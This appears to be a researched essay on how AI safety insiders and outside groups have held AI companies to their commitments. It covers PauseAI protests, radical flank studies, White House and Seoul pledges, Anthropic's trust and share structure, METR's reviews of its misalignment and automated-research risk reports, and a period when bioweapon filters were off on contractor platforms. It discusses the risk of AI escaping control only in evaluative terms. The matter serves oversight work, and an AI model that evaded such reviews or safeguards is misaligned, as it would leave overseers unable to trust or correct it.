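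MIRI is a useful comparison for the insiders. The community began with similar norms, but ten years later those outside the companies were mostly asking for stricter limits while Anthropic's leaders were asking for more flexibility. This could have happened because jobs and equity affected people's judgement, or because the people who took the jobs were more optimistic from the start. Campaigners have incentives too, since a group that raises money by warning of extinction would find it awkward to say that the danger had shrunk.

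PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, never adopted the norm of quiet persuasion. It protests and lobbies for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and forbids its members to break the law. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the climate movement had taught him not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He thought some people in AI safety still divided the companies into good and bad ones when all of them were in the same race.

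The protests were very small at first. Elmore said in 2024 that people who truly understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

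### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In 2023 the same organisation had published a one-sentence warning about extinction that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed.

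The new statement united people who had rarely agreed before. Its signers include Soares of MIRI, the heads of PauseAI, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the British government's institute. Émile Torres, one of the safety community's harshest critics, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that all the signers saw a threat in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

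Some of the charges are stronger than others. The signers say Anthropic weakened its safety policy "quietly". It did weaken the policy, but it announced the largest change and gave its reasons. They also complain that Anthropic is racing, though every leading company is trying to automate AI research. They single out Anthropic because, they say, it is the only one that presents itself as a safety company. That is fair if its reputation helps it recruit people who would otherwise refuse to join the race. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

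Hendrycks has also claimed that some groups sympathised with the statement but were afraid to sign it. This could well be true, given how many non-profits hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, need access to its models or have friends there. But he was promoting the statement, and in 2023 he had become an adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, though for a token salary. His claim is also hard to check because nobody has named the groups. A group might have declined because it thought the wording unfair, considered other companies worse, or didn't want its name next to Verdon's. Fear would be a better explanation if the groups that depended most on Anthropic were the least likely to sign, and if some of them later said they had been afraid.

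### Do radicals help moderates?

Insiders sometimes worry that protesters will make the whole movement look unreasonable. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned in 2025 that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Sociologists call the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones a *radical flank effect*, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Radicals can make moderates look sensible by comparison, draw attention to the issue or give officials a reason to negotiate with someone milder. They can also give opponents an excuse to dismiss the whole movement.

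The sociologist Herbert Haines, who introduced the term, found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money in the 1960s as radical groups became prominent. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in 2022 with experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderate group then seemed less extreme.

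A study of real protests supports this. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, although the survey could not prove that one caused the other. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the study, told Transformer about a similar case. The public disliked Insulate Britain for blocking roads, but her organisation credits the group with making home insulation a much bigger issue, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes.

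Violence is riskier. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2006 and found that having an armed group on the same side brought no general advantage and tended to reduce participation. AI safety faced a small version of this problem in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist from the group Stop AI had allegedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

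It isn't clear that any of this applies to PauseAI. In the experiments, radical tactics helped the moderate group but a radical agenda did not. PauseAI has an ambitious demand but lawful, rather polite tactics, so the research gives little reason to expect it to make insiders look more reasonable or to do them much harm. The moderate groups in these studies were also independent campaigners. An Anthropic researcher who argues for caution at work might gain from protesters outside the building, because she can tell her managers that the alternative to listening to her is worse. But her colleagues might also start to see anyone who raises the subject as siding with the protesters.

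## What has made insiders keep their commitments?

Protesters and former employees can shame a company for breaking its word only if someone finds out that it did. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House. Among other things, they said they would test their models for dangers, protect the weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system to monitor them.

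### How many promises did the companies keep?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. A company scored a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

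The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public proof, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Say what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
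| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insiders who might steal weights | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises with the most public proof were easy to keep or useful to the companies. Describing what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Labelling AI-made sound and images had the highest average of any promise, 92%, but half the companies had nothing to label because they made no models that produce either. The other half still averaged 84%.

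Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but kept quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies don't have the same reason to keep these rewards quiet, since outsiders need to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight promises required the companies to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because we don't know what the same companies would have done without them. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit with what the first group was already doing in its ordinary business.

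The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, that defined which risks it would consider intolerable. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

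Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published a framework. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen companies had not kept all their promises. Meta was among them, although it had published a framework. It is hard to count how many companies have kept the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

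### Who controls Anthropic now?

Anthropic has tried to bind itself through its ownership structure. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who are supposed to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust and gave its seven founders a special share.

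Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale, describes how control of the company is divided. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9%, and the filing warns them that they generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

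Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep this control even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The trust's power has no end date, but the founders' control ends once the company that holds their special share has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

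The trust can't block a model's release by itself. Trustees who thought a planned release was unsafe could urge the board to delay it, and could replace the four directors they control if those directors refused. But the trustees would first have to learn of the danger, and the company might release the model before they could finish this process. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who doesn't expect much from the trust because it has no say in daily decisions.

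The trustees' backgrounds make this problem worse. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge whether a model was dangerous.

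Critics have also worried since the start that somebody could abolish the trust. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors, and the required majority was to grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

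The rules are now clearer, and outside investors have less power over the trust. Dissolving it requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The danger comes more from inside the company than it did before. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model, and Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way.

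Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the shares began trading, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion, so both groups have a financial reason to oppose a long delay.

Requiring all seven founders to agree is a stronger protection if they think independently. If each independently had a 50% chance of wanting to dissolve the trust, all seven would want to less than 1% of the time. If they always reached the same decision, the chance would be 50%. The founders left OpenAI for the same reasons and have run a company together for more than five years, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

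Anthropic's best defence is that the new structure protects its leaders from the stock market. Shareholders can't vote Amodei out for delaying a model, as they could at many listed companies. On the first day of trading, he said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Eleven days later he announced a six-week delay, which is some early evidence that Anthropic will keep this promise.

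But shareholders can still sell their shares, and Anthropic will need more money. It had $131 billion before it went public and raised about $107 billion more, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Ann Lipton, a law professor whom Tangermann also quotes, thinks this need for money is the real limit on what the trust and founders can do for society.

The law does little more to hold Anthropic to its commitments. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects, but it has room to decide what balance is fair. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if it gets the balance wrong. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no equivalent of the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's non-profit. There is no public record of the trustees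 overruling the founders, which could mean that the two groups agree or that the trust is weak.

### What did METR find, and what could it not check?

Outside reviewers can tell the public whether a company's account of its own safety is believable. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic published in August. Anthropic had called the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models "very low" in February, but concluded in the August report that it was low as of July.

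In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve.

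The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its reasoning and examples but couldn't look for evidence the company had left out. Anthropic also had the right to block their review or remove any part of it, although it did neither.

METR had earlier found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So a reviewer without legal power can still influence what a company says about itself.

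On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms, under which six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic could not veto METR's publication of its risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Companies have a motive not to admit this, but METR could say it as an outsider. However, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the finding did not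 oblige the company to stop.

METR also could not show the public much of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason in a report about speeding up AI research, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

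The August risk report also revealed a serious, large-scale decoupling of Anthropic's practice from its policy, whether or not anybody intended it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this because Anthropic reported it, which is a point in favour of regular risk reports, but a company can miss a failure or decide to leave it out.

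For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts graded eight AI companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and plans for controlling very advanced AI. They used public information and a questionnaire that companies could decline to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

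The index grades a company's practices by the experts' standards, so a company with weak promises could keep them all and still get a D. The grades also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The institute actively campaigns against the race to superintelligence, which is a reason to read the grades with some care, although the experts who award them work elsewhere.

### Which features of a commitment help?

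Insiders sometimes keep a commitment when nothing forces them to, even when doing so harms them greatly, as Anthropic did with its two limits on military use. Formal mechanisms matter most when a company's leaders would rather not keep their word. The table compares the main mechanisms, including several from outside AI companies.

| Device | Who can enforce it? | Who can change it? | Has it been tested? |
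|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises | Nobody | Each company can drop them without a penalty | Companies showed public proof for 53% on average |
| Seoul frameworks | Nobody directly, though California makes large developers follow what they publish | Each company | 12 of 20 companies published one |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, by replacing directors | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | No public conflict yet |
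| METR's reviews | METR can publish its objections but can't stop a model | Anthropic, which grants the access | METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public |
| State conditions on OpenAI's non-profit | Delaware and California | OpenAI, but it must warn California before the largest changes | Not yet, though both states had already made OpenAI change its plans |
| Copyleft in Linux | Any copyright owner, in court | Everyone who owns code still in the kernel | German courts have enforced the licence since 2004 |
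| Project Zero's deadlines | Project Zero, by publishing the flaw | Google | Vendors fixed 97% of flaws in time, counting the two extra weeks |

Precise wording clearly helps outsiders see whether a company has kept a promise. To get out of a precise promise, the company has to break or rewrite it, which is easier to notice than quietly stretching a vague one. The two researchers who scored the White House promises initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements, largely because the promises were vague. There is much less evidence that precision makes companies comply. Neither OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power nor Anthropic's promise to pause lasted, though both were unusually precise.

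The evidence that independent enforcers help insiders keep their commitments is moderately strong but comes from few cases. Delaware and California did not depend on OpenAI and could make it leave its non-profit in control. OpenAI's own board depended on the staff and could not uphold its dismissal of Altman. METR depends on companies' permission to inspect them. Project Zero shows that an enforcer can work for a technology company, provided it isn't the company it is checking.

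Hardly any AI company has been penalized for breaking a safety promise, so it is hard to say how much penalties help in AI. The best evidence is how often vendors meet Project Zero's deadlines, but there is no comparison group.

Penalties can also discourage honesty, as Karnofsky argued about the promise to pause. Anthropic might have been slower to reveal its eleven months of unfiltered chats if doing so had automatically forced it to stop work. Penalties therefore probably work better when inspectors can find such failures themselves.

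Linux is the strongest evidence that a commitment lasts when many parties must agree to change it, because the copyright owners' veto so clearly explains why its licence has lasted. But it is only one case, and the veto would also make the licence very hard to improve. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon is a smaller example, since neither side could change it alone, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without asking anyone outside the company.
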